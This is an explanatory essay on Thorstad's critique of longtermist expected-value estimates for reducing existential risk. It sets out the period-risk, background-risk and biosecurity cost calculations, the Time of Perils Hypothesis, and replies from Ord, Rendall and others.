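# Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk": the argument and the replies

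## Which estimates does Thorstad dispute, and what does he grant?

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that several well-known estimates of the value of preventing human extinction are far too high. The estimates come from longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, on strong versions of the view, the overriding one. For many longtermists, the top priority is reducing existential risk, which is the risk that humanity goes extinct or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Much of their case is arithmetic. If the future could hold an enormous number of people, even slightly improving humanity's odds of reaching it looks worth more than almost anything else a donor or government could fund. Thorstad accepts most of the ethics behind this reasoning but disputes the numbers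 used in it.

### The numbers

Thorstad first takes up a calculation from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supposes that humanity never settles space, never creates minds in software, and keeps a steady population of one billion on Earth for another billion years. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom regards this scenario as conservative, because a future in space could hold far more people. He then considers cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. Since 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, that cut is worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

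The product is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a one per cent chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of ten lives, even though it would never save exactly ten people.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. For comparison, Thorstad cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that about $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from malaria. He does this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the working paper behind the 2024 article. He converts the estimate to a benchmark of roughly $100 per life-year, which is consistent with the person living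 another fifty years. He thinks this benchmark is generous to longtermists because it leaves out any long-run benefits of healthier and richer populations.

At fourteen cents a life, asteroid detection saved about 36,000 people in expectation for what it costs to save one with bed nets. Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in existential risk would save 10^8 lives in expectation. Saving that many at GiveWell's rate would cost $500 billion, so the reduction would be a better deal than bed nets at any lower price.

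Thorstad cites Greaves and MacAskill's fourteen-cent asteroid estimate to show how large longtermist claims have become, but he does not recompute it. He instead reworks their projections of how many people might live in the future. His other main target is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) of the cost of saving lives by investing in biosecurity.

### What it means to reduce a risk

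A ten per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk can be relative, which leaves 18 per cent, or absolute, which leaves 10 per cent. In general, a relative reduction by f takes a risk r to (1 - f)r, and an absolute reduction takes it to r - f. Bostrom's multiplication works only with an absolute reduction, because a relative one would have to be multiplied by the starting risk as well. Thorstad puts little weight on this distinction. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, it makes a difference of a factor of five, and the discrepancies he cares about are much bigger.

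Time matters more, because humanity faces the risk of extinction in every century. Period risk, r, is the probability of extinction within one period, here a century, given survival up to it. Cumulative risk is the probability of extinction at some point in a long stretch of N periods. If r stays constant, humanity survives all N periods with probability (1 - r)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 - (1 - r)^N.

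If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 36.6 per cent, so the cumulative risk is about 63.4 per cent. If people alive today halve the risk in their own century, to 0.5 per cent, and the risk in the other 99 centuries stays the same, the cumulative risk drops to 63.2 per cent. If the risk were halved in all 100 centuries, the cumulative risk would drop to 39 per cent.

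Bostrom's estimate requires a reduction in cumulative risk, because he assumes the intervention has a 10^-8 chance of securing all 10^16 lives, which are spread over ten million centuries.

Thorstad charges longtermists with three mistakes. First, they state the benefits of their projects as changes in cumulative risk, although people alive now can mostly affect only the period risk in their own and nearby centuries. Second, they ignore background risk, the extinction risk from all sources an intervention does not touch, which may cause extinction later even if the intervention works. Third, they neglect population dynamics by multiplying a region's carrying capacity, the largest population it could support, by a length of time, without asking how many people are likely to live there. Thorstad claims that these choices have inflated the estimates by many orders of magnitude.

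### What he grants and what he leaves out

Thorstad grants his opponents nearly all the ethical assumptions they could want. He adopts a broadly totalist view of population, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so an extra happy person in the year 50,000 makes the world better. He takes a broadly consequentialist approach to acts that affect existential risk, judging them by their results, and his models rank options by expected value. He also does not dispute the assumption that the future will be worth living in, though he calls it controversial. He says he starts from this framework because it is often thought the most charitable to people who want to reduce existential risk.

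Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so they leave out futures in which humanity survives under, say, a permanent worldwide tyranny. He defends this partly on the ground that many of the estimates he criticises have the same restriction, and he does not want to be accused of "fiddling with modeling assumptions". He adds that including such catastrophes would complicate the models a good deal, and that on many views little of value would follow them anyway, so counting them as extinctions distorts the result only slightly. Readers who disagree can take his conclusions to apply to extinction alone.

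The other exclusion matters more. Apart from a brief discussion near the end, the working paper sets aside the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad had already argued against that hypothesis elsewhere. In the opening post of his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he wrote that the estimates will be too high unless the hypothesis is true. Many of the replies to him start from that condition.

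### Why argue on the longtermists' own terms

There are many other ways to resist longtermism. One can hold that adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, discount the well-being of future people, or put duties to repair past injustice before duties to the far future. Emma Curran, in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, is among the critics who question aggregation, the adding up of benefits across very many people. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, grants longtermists their account of value and their consequentialism, and rejects only the rule that one must choose whatever has the highest expected utility. He would replace it with a risk-sensitive decision theory that may give extra weight to worse outcomes.

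Thorstad thinks many such objections are hard to sustain if the numbers are accepted. Suppose a future life counts for only a hundredth as much as a present one. The asteroid programme would then cost $14 for the equivalent of one present life, which still beats bed nets by a factor of more than 350. Some objections don't depend on the size of the future. If adding happy people has no value, for example, it doesn't matter how many of them there might be. But an objection that only reduces the value of the far future by some factor needs a lower starting estimate, and Thorstad offers one.

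Thorstad explained his strategy of conceding the ethics in an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, where he says that he wants to meet his opponent "on her own turf". Longtermists therefore cannot dismiss his argument as the product of a moral theory they don't share. But the argument then depends on facts about future risk and future population, and a longtermist who can defend different estimates gets the large numbers back. An objection that rejected totalism outright would not be vulnerable in this way.

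### How the paper came about

Thorstad laid the groundwork in March 2022 with *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Longtermists often believe both that humanity faces a high risk of extinction this century and that reducing the risk has astronomical value. He argued that these beliefs are in tension because, across a range of models, a high risk lowers the value of reducing it, since a humanity in constant danger can expect a shorter future. This is counterintuitive, as people usually do more about probable threats than about improbable ones. The later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023.

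*Mistakes* extends the criticism from the general models to particular published estimates. Thorstad began it as a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, on 27 May 2023. The repost by Eevee and Thorstad (2023) followed on 3 July on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many longtermists belong to it. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published the full working paper the same month, two years after it issued *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in the same working paper series. Thorstad was a research fellow there until August 2023, according to his CV. The fifth blog post, on the implications, is dated 3 November 2023.

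*Ethics* published the paper online on 9 September 2024 and in its October 2024 issue, with the word "Three" removed from the title. In the introductions to the working paper and the submitted draft, Thorstad wrote that under many assumptions the corrected value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". He recalled in a forum comment that a referee found this too weak, because the only assumptions worth considering were those that made the value extremely small. He therefore wrote instead that under many assumptions "short-termist interventions will be more valuable than long-termist interventions", even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed.

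The draft and published sentences make different claims. A project that saved a year of life for $50 would be far from astronomically valuable, but it would be twice as good as the $100 benchmark. The draft sentence allows for such a project, so a longtermist could accept it and still give to the same causes. The published sentence is about which option is better, and a modest change in one input can reverse that ranking.

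### Ord's complaint about the title

The title alludes to a chapter by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and Toby Ord objected to the allusion. Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk whose estimates Thorstad cites. He left a series of comments under the forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, attacked principles people use to judge how much good an individual does as part of a group. One is the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each participant with an equal fraction of the joint result. In Parfit's example, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. I can be one of the four, or I can go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case someone else will take my place. My share of the miners would be twenty-five, so on this view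 I should help raise the lift. But then a hundred people live, whereas a hundred and ten live if I go elsewhere. The error is in the moral principle, since everyone in the example agrees on the facts.

Ord found nothing of that sort in Thorstad's paper. He said both sides use the same moral mathematics, one big expected value calculation over the well-being of all future people, and disagree about how risk and population will change over time. He thought Thorstad had shown that the modellers relied on assumptions that might mislead because they were not stated prominently, but not that the modellers had made mistakes. He liked that Thorstad brought those assumptions out, but thought Thorstad's replacements were more misleading than the originals. He also found the framing a little insulting to colleagues, and suggested that a philosopher who doubts an assumption should say that the opponent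 made it and explain why it is unsafe.

Ord is right about the comparison with Parfit. None of the three charges concerns what makes an outcome good or how to divide credit for it, and Thorstad writes that Bostrom's claim is "not strictly speaking false" but misleading. "Mistake" is easier to defend in its everyday sense. A modeller who leaves out, without good reason, something that would substantially change the answer has made a mistake, whether or not the ethics is sound. Longtermists dispute whether the omissions Thorstad identifies meet those conditions. Thorstad replied under the post with one line of thanks, and "mistakes" stayed in the title when the paper was published.

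## How much do the estimates fall when risk recurs and has many sources?

Bostrom's multiplication works only if humanity has at least a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries after the intervention. Thorstad calculates how low the risk per century would have to be for that, assuming the risk is constant.

### The risk level behind a one-in-a-hundred-million chance

At a constant risk r per century, humanity survives ten million centuries with probability (1 - r)^10,000,000. Setting this equal to 10^-8 and taking natural logarithms gives 10,000,000 × ln(1 - r) = -18.42. For very small r, ln(1 - r) is almost exactly -r, so r is about 1.84 × 10^-6. Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6, which would give a survival chance of about 1.1 × 10^-7, eleven times the required 10^-8. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which uses only the order of magnitude.

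Many longtermists put today's risk far higher. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, including catastrophes other than extinction, in the coming century. The median answer in a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Those figures are roughly a hundred thousand times the level Bostrom's scenario allows. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries would be about one in 10^969,000. Even at 1 per cent, it would be about one in 10^43,600.

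Thorstad concludes that a cut in risk that Bostrom describes as one-millionth of one percentage point is, in a natural sense, enormous. This follows if the intervention must lower the risk by itself. But the calculation gives only the level at which risk must settle, and Ord objects that it might settle there for other reasons.

Thorstad also objects that people alive now have little influence over risk in distant centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks whether institutions founded today to combat extinction, or their successors, will still exist in millions of years.

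Lowering the risk of extinction for the next few centuries doesn't help much if the risk then returns to its old level. Suppose people could eliminate it for the next ten centuries. Humanity would afterwards face the same prospects as it does today, so the benefit would be exactly ten centuries of life. With Bostrom's steady population of one billion, that is 10^10 lives of a hundred years each, a millionth of the 10^16 in his scenario.

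A permanent but partial cut in risk can be worth even less. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, to 18 per cent, raises that to about 4.6. A 90 per cent cut in every century, to 2 per cent, would add 45 centuries, which is a large gain but still tiny compared with ten million.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate

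Bostrom's figure was an illustration and did not include a cost. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) worked out the cost of bringing human and animal health systems around the world up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year over five years and prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Allowing for upkeep and upgrades, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century's protection at about $250 billion. They assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by only 1 per cent, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to overcome medical countermeasures.

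Their formula for the cost of saving one life-year is C/(N × L × R). C is the $250 billion and R is the 1 per cent relative reduction. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century without the programme, and L is the number of life-years one would destroy. They calculated L by imagining a population of ten billion surviving for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the result to 10^16. This equals ten billion people for a million years, or 10,000 centuries.

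The hard part is estimating N, which they did in three ways. Model 1 uses the 2008 conference survey, in which the median respondent gave a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that an engineered one would.

Model 2 starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a global pandemic from a laboratory accident in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include research in other countries. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

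Model 3 extrapolates from past terrorism and war. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If patterns like this extend to events that kill more than five billion people, and a tenth of those events end in extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about one in a million.

With the other inputs fixed, the cost per life-year is $0.0025/N, where N is the estimate written as a fraction. That is $0.125 for the 2 per cent estimate and about $1,600 for the lowest estimate in Model 2.

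### Replacing 10,000 centuries with 1/r

Under the formula, the programme saves all 10,000 centuries whenever it prevents a biological extinction. Thorstad allows for the possibility that humanity survives the pathogen and then dies out from something else. Let r be the total risk of extinction per century and b the biological part of it. The programme lowers this century's risk by 0.01b and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

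With ten billion people alive, each century holds 10^12 life-years, which Thorstad counts only if humanity reaches the end of that century. If humanity survives the present century, it has this century's life-years, then a chance of 1 - r of completing the next century, then a chance of (1 - r)^2 of completing the one after, and so on. The expected total is

10^12 × (1 + (1 - r) + (1 - r)^2 + ...) = 10^12/r life-years.

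The programme makes that outcome more likely by 0.01b, so it gains 10^12 × 0.01b/r life-years. Strictly, the sum should stop after 10,000 centuries, but at a risk of 1 per cent or more the later terms are too small to matter.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own gain is 0.01b × 10^16 life-years, so the correction amounts to replacing 10,000 centuries with 1/r centuries. That is 100 centuries at a risk of 1 per cent and five at 20 per cent. Each original cost therefore goes up by a factor of 10,000r, which is 100 in the one case and 2,000 in the other. Applied to their values of N, it gives these costs per life-year:

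| | N per century | Original cost | Cost at r = 1% | Cost at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (survey) | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Model 2 (laboratories) | 1.6 × 10^-6 to 8 × 10^-5 | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $160,000 | $63,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 (terrorism and war) | 5 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

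Biological risk cannot exceed total risk, so the lowest cost for Model 1 at r = 1% uses a biological risk of 1 per cent instead of 2. Only Model 1 at r = 1% costs less than the benchmark of $100 per life-year, and only if biological risk is above 0.25 per cent.

Thorstad's published table makes biosecurity look more cost-effective than this one does, because he gives the lower N in Model 1 as 0.005, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005. His highest costs for that model, $50 and $1,000, are therefore ten times too low. The error is visible in his table, which lists 0.005 beside the original cost of $5, although the formula would give $0.50. He also gives $13 as the lowest cost at r = 1%, but his footnote says that he capped biological risk at 1%, which gives $25. Correcting these errors raises the costs and so strengthens his case.

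### One mistake or two?

Thorstad reached his final figures in two stages. He first added background risk and assumed that the programme cuts biological risk by 1 per cent in every century, which is how he reads the original paper. He then limited the cut to the present century, to correct what he saw as a confusion of cumulative risk with period risk.

The original paper doesn't support that reading. Millett and Snyder-Beattie define N as the number of threats in one century, and the $250 billion buys "1 century's worth of global protection". At that price, protecting all 10,000 centuries would cost $2.5 quadrillion. Apart from the slips in Model 1, Thorstad's final figures fit this one-century programme, while his intermediate figures describe a programme that nobody had costed.

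Ord complained under the forum post of Thorstad's paper that he could not see how ignoring background risk was very different from focusing on cumulative risk. He has a good case for the biosecurity estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made one questionable assumption, that if humanity escapes a biological catastrophe this century, it will survive for the full million years. A critic can describe this as ignoring background risk or as treating a cut in one century's risk as a cut in cumulative risk, but the correction is the same factor of 10,000r.

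Thorstad's two stages separate the charges, but the result is odd. If the programme cut biological risk in every century, it would gain about 10^12 × 0.01b/r^2 life-years. At r = 1%, 1/r^2 is 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in the original estimate. Adding background risk therefore changes nothing apart from the cap in Model 1, and the whole hundredfold increase in cost comes from restricting the cut to one century. At r = 20%, adding background risk multiplies the cost by 400, and restricting the cut to one century multiplies it by only another five.

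Ord also thought it reasonable to give humanity the expected lifespan of a typical species. On a constant-risk model, an expected future of a million years corresponds to a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, which makes the factor of 10,000r equal to one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore implicitly set total risk at 0.01 per cent per century, so it is a little unfair to say that they ignored background risk. But that total is smaller than the biological risk in Model 1, which is at least 0.05 per cent, so the two inputs are consistent only if biological risk falls sharply after this century.

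The mismatch comes from a separate flaw, which Thorstad describes in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N and L separately and multiplied them. This treats the number of catastrophes to expect as independent of the length of the future, but riskier futures tend to be shorter. Suppose there is an even chance that biological risk is 2 per cent in every century or 0.01 per cent in every century, and that no other risk exists. The average N is about 0.01 and the average L is about 5 × 10^15 life-years, so their product is 5 × 10^13. Yet N × L is 10^12 in both cases, because N is the risk per century and L is 10^12 divided by that risk. Multiplying the averages therefore overstates the stakes by a factor of fifty.

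The condition in Thorstad's footnote is too strong, since it implies that the multiplication is safe only if the product N × L × R never varies. It would be enough for the factors to be independent, but N and L are not. Ord found this point more intriguing than the criticism about background risk and wished that Thorstad had developed it.

### How far the biosecurity case falls

Dividing $250 billion by the corrected gain gives a cost of $25 × r/b per life-year, so the cost depends only on the biological share of total risk. If all extinction risk were biological, the programme would cost $25 per life-year. It costs less than the benchmark whenever biological risk is more than a quarter of the total, whether the total is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

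That makes the most dramatic numbers in the table less persuasive. The $3.1 million figure combines a total risk of 20 per cent with a biological risk of 0.00016 per cent. Few of Thorstad's opponents believe both that humanity is in grave danger and that hardly any of the danger is biological. According to *High risk, low reward*, many of those who estimate a high total risk, including Ord, attribute a large fraction of it to bioterrorism and misaligned artificial intelligence. Models 2 and 3 give low figures partly because they rely on historical data and leave out future advances in biotechnology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard as the main source of risk.

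In the 2008 survey, the same group of people gave both estimates, with medians of 19 per cent for extinction from all causes and 2 per cent for extinction from engineered pandemics. On those figures the programme costs about $240 per life-year, 2.4 times as much as bed nets. An equally effective programme at a third of the price would be more cost-effective than bed nets, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought far cheaper ways of reducing extinction risk probably existed.

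Their main question, though, was how to divide a biosecurity budget. They estimated that the same health programme costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year when it prevents biological disasters that kill tens of thousands, and more when it prevents smaller incidents. At a total risk of 1 per cent, preventing extinction is still cheaper per life-year on all three models. At 20 per cent, it is still cheaper on Models 1 and 3, but the range for Model 2 overlaps with the range for disasters. So their advice to give more attention to the worst cases largely holds after the correction. Thorstad undermines the inference from that advice to the claim that biosecurity is a better use of money than bed nets.

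Constant risk has much the same effect on these sums as a discount rate, since it makes each later century count for less. A risk of 20 per cent per century is equivalent to discounting at about 0.22 per cent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had themselves tried a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which raised the cost on Model 1 to between $770 and $30,000. *High risk, low reward* suggests that critics who want to give the far future less weight may not need the contested view that later well-being matters less in itself, because a high enough risk of extinction would produce much of the same reduction.

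### Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

The biosecurity calculation is one case of a more general result. Let v be the value of one century of human life. If risk stays constant at r per century, surviving this century is worth v/r, so an absolute cut of f in this century's risk is worth f × v/r. A relative cut of f lowers the risk by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = f × v.

An absolute cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 of a century when the risk is 20 per cent per century. When the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same cut is worth half a century, a hundred times as much, because the future it protects is a hundred times longer. A relative cut, such as halving the risk, is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because at the higher risk it removes a larger threat but protects a proportionally shorter future.

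The formulas also allow a fairer version of the charge against Bostrom. In his scenario one century holds 10^9 lives, so an expected gain of 10^8 lives is a tenth of a century's value. At constant risk, a relative cut of 10 per cent in this century alone would achieve that, for instance from 20 to 18 per cent. That cut of two percentage points is two million times the one Bostrom named, so he does make the task look far too easy if risk stays high. Thorstad describes a harder task, holding risk at two in a million for ten million centuries, because he calculates what it would take to have a 10^-8 chance of the entire future. Matching Bostrom's hundred million lives doesn't require this, since shorter futures contain people too.

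Thorstad calls the effect of r a "dialectical flip". People who want more spent on preventing extinction usually argue that the risk is high, and sceptics reply that it is low. If risk is constant and spending lowers it by a fixed number of percentage points, each side's claim supports the other's conclusion. If spending instead lowers risk by a fixed fraction, the level of risk makes no difference. Thorstad concedes that reducing risk may be harder when it is already low, which would weaken the reversal. The reversal also doesn't apply in the same way to a single threat. A campaigner for biosecurity who expects a fixed relative cut still gains by showing that biological risk is high, because that raises b/r. Only high risk from other sources counts against the programme.

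The underlying model comes from Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). In this simple model, the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and Ord asked what further assumptions would make it vast. In his comments under Thorstad's post, he wrote that he had made broadly the same point about high risk in *The Precipice*, where he called it contrary to our intuitions. He was a bit surprised that Thorstad cited the book at this point as an endorsement of the Time of Perils Hypothesis and not for the argument they shared. He and Thorstad agree about what follows if risk stays high, but Ord considers persistently high risk a more contentious assumption than the million-year future it would replace.

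## Is a small chance of lasting safety enough to restore the large numbers?

Thorstad's calculations keep risk constant, and many of his critics attack that assumption. They claim that humanity has some chance of becoming safe for millions of years, for reasons other than a health programme or an asteroid survey. In that case, anything that gets humanity through a dangerous century also saves the long future that follows.

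In comments under Thorstad's forum post, Ord agreed that a species can last a billion years only if its risk averages about one in a billion per year. But he noted that the nautilus lineage has survived for some 500 million years, so risks of roughly that size do occur. He argued that Bostrom's estimate therefore requires only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk falls that low, and his best guess of that chance was much higher. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself give an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

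A one-in-a-million chance that humanity lasts a billion years, once it gets through this century, helps Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. An intervention would have to cut this century's risk by a full percentage point to add 10^-8 to the overall chance of lasting that long. If the chance of later safety were 10 per cent, a cut of one in ten million would be enough. The nautilus is also an imperfect guide to humanity's prospects, because it has never faced risks from technology of its own.

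In a comment on the first of Thorstad's blog posts on the mistakes, Dan Keys gave an example with two periods. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. Its overall chance is one in a million. Raising the first chance from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, a relative gain of 1 per cent, adds 10^-8 to the overall chance, as Bostrom's calculation requires, even though nobody in the example has any influence over the later period.

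Thorstad answered that a constant rate is a reasonable rough average if risk varies little between centuries, but a bad one if it varies a lot. He added that averaging would then overvalue the future, since danger concentrated early leaves fewer expected centuries than the same danger spread out. That is true, but concentrating the danger early also makes an early cut in risk more valuable, because less danger follows it.

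### Averaging over possible levels of risk

In a forum post, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) questioned Thorstad's scepticism about space as a refuge. In a wider critique later that April, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he argued that nobody should be sure of any single rate of extinction.

One of his examples starts from the *Stern Review* on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Suppose the two views are equally credible and Ng's rate is 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then the average of the chances under each rate, which is 18 per cent, nearly all of it from Ng's rate.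 Averaging the rates instead would give 0.055 per cent a year, and wrongly put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at 0.4 per cent. The low estimate counts for more the further ahead one looks, because humanity would probably be extinct by then if the high rate were correct.

A small chance of lasting safety makes the expected future longer, but it doesn't always make prevention more valuable. If risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, however high or low the risk is. Averaging over different possible constant levels of risk therefore gives the same value. For a fixed relative cut, the value of prevention is very large only if risk is high now and much lower later, as the Time of Perils Hypothesis says.

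### How short and how safe

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models the hypothesis as N dangerous centuries at risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk s. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, they gain, in centuries of life,

f × [1 - (1 - r)^N] + f × r × (1 - r)^(N - 1) × (1 - s)/s.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than f. In the other part, f × r is the chance that the cut prevents extinction this century, (1 - r)^(N - 1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and (1 - s)/s is the expected number of safe centuries after that. A 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk gives these gains:

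| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

Thorstad's own table stops at a later risk of 0.01 per cent. The last row here applies his formula to a risk of one in a million, which is close to the level Bostrom's scenario requires. Safety must also arrive soon. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of death only this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second has about one chance in 10^35 of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

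The same cut in risk, worth 0.1 centuries under constant risk, is worth another 1.6 centuries if we give 1 per cent credence to the hypothesis that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent. The hypothesis can therefore supply most of the value even if it is very improbable.

### Why would the danger end?

Rendall's answer relies partly on a distinction he takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt between continuing threats and the dangers of a transition. Asteroids and nuclear weapons are a continuing threat, so the chance of disaster builds up over time. Artificial superintelligence, by contrast, might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives, the danger may not persist. If humanity runs a 10 per cent risk once, its chance of survival is 90 per cent, but if it runs that risk every century, its chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in 38,000.

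Rendall adds that some feared dangers may not exist. If superintelligence is impossible, it won't become a threat however long humanity waits. He also thinks a benign superintelligence or settlements in space might protect people from other dangers. In his view, one could reasonably put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. A reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5 or 50 per cent. Rendall replied that the estimate was his subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5 per cent was too low.

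Thorstad wants a better reason to expect risk to fall. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and since future technology will be more powerful, their reasoning suggests that risk will rise. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines three explanations of why it might fall instead.

Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its new powers. Thorstad finds this short on detail, so he considers particular virtues, such as unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people merged with all the others, the merged country would have twenty times as many people to look after, so reducing existential risk would be at most twenty times as important to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be below seven. Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

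Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should devote more of their resources to safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. Under a range of conditions, the best allocation of resources reduces risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that the most feared dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that research into safety can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at Earth. Societies also may not choose the best allocation, because each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

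Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but he expects that establishing them would take many millennia, and by then the dangerous period would have lasted too long.

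Thorstad leaves out the argument that artificial intelligence could itself end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This gap is serious because several of his critics rely on that argument.

Risk must also stay low. In a 2023 working paper, Thorstad treats this as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for people who don't yet exist, and it could do little to monitor or punish its successors. He calculates that if the present generation runs a 10 per cent risk, a hundred thousand later ones must run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. The arithmetic is right, but it makes the task look harder than it is, because later generations don't have to make up for a danger their ancestors survived. One generation that runs a 10 per cent risk reduces humanity's long-term chance of survival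 by a tenth, though a hundred such generations would reduce it to almost zero.

Ord thought this section of the paper very good. In *The Precipice*, he discusses, as one strategy, a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a smaller share of a finite risk budget than the last. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved every century, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of never going extinct. Thorstad asks whether people alive today may bind later generations who had no say in it.

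### Does a 1 per cent credence need an argument?

In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis "probably false", and in the conclusion he calls the arguments for it "inconclusive". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value calculation. If a model with 99 per cent credence implies low stakes and one with 1 per cent implies extremely high stakes, the expected stakes are high. To avoid that result, a critic must show that the most favourable model is vanishingly unlikely, or that an equally serious possibility cancels it out.

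Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, illustrates the idea by supposing a 10 per cent chance that humanity could in principle reduce its risk to about zero and, if it could, a 10 per cent chance that after averting one catastrophe it would reach that point before another destroyed it. Averting the catastrophe is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if it guaranteed lasting safety. That reduction matters little if the future could be vast enough.

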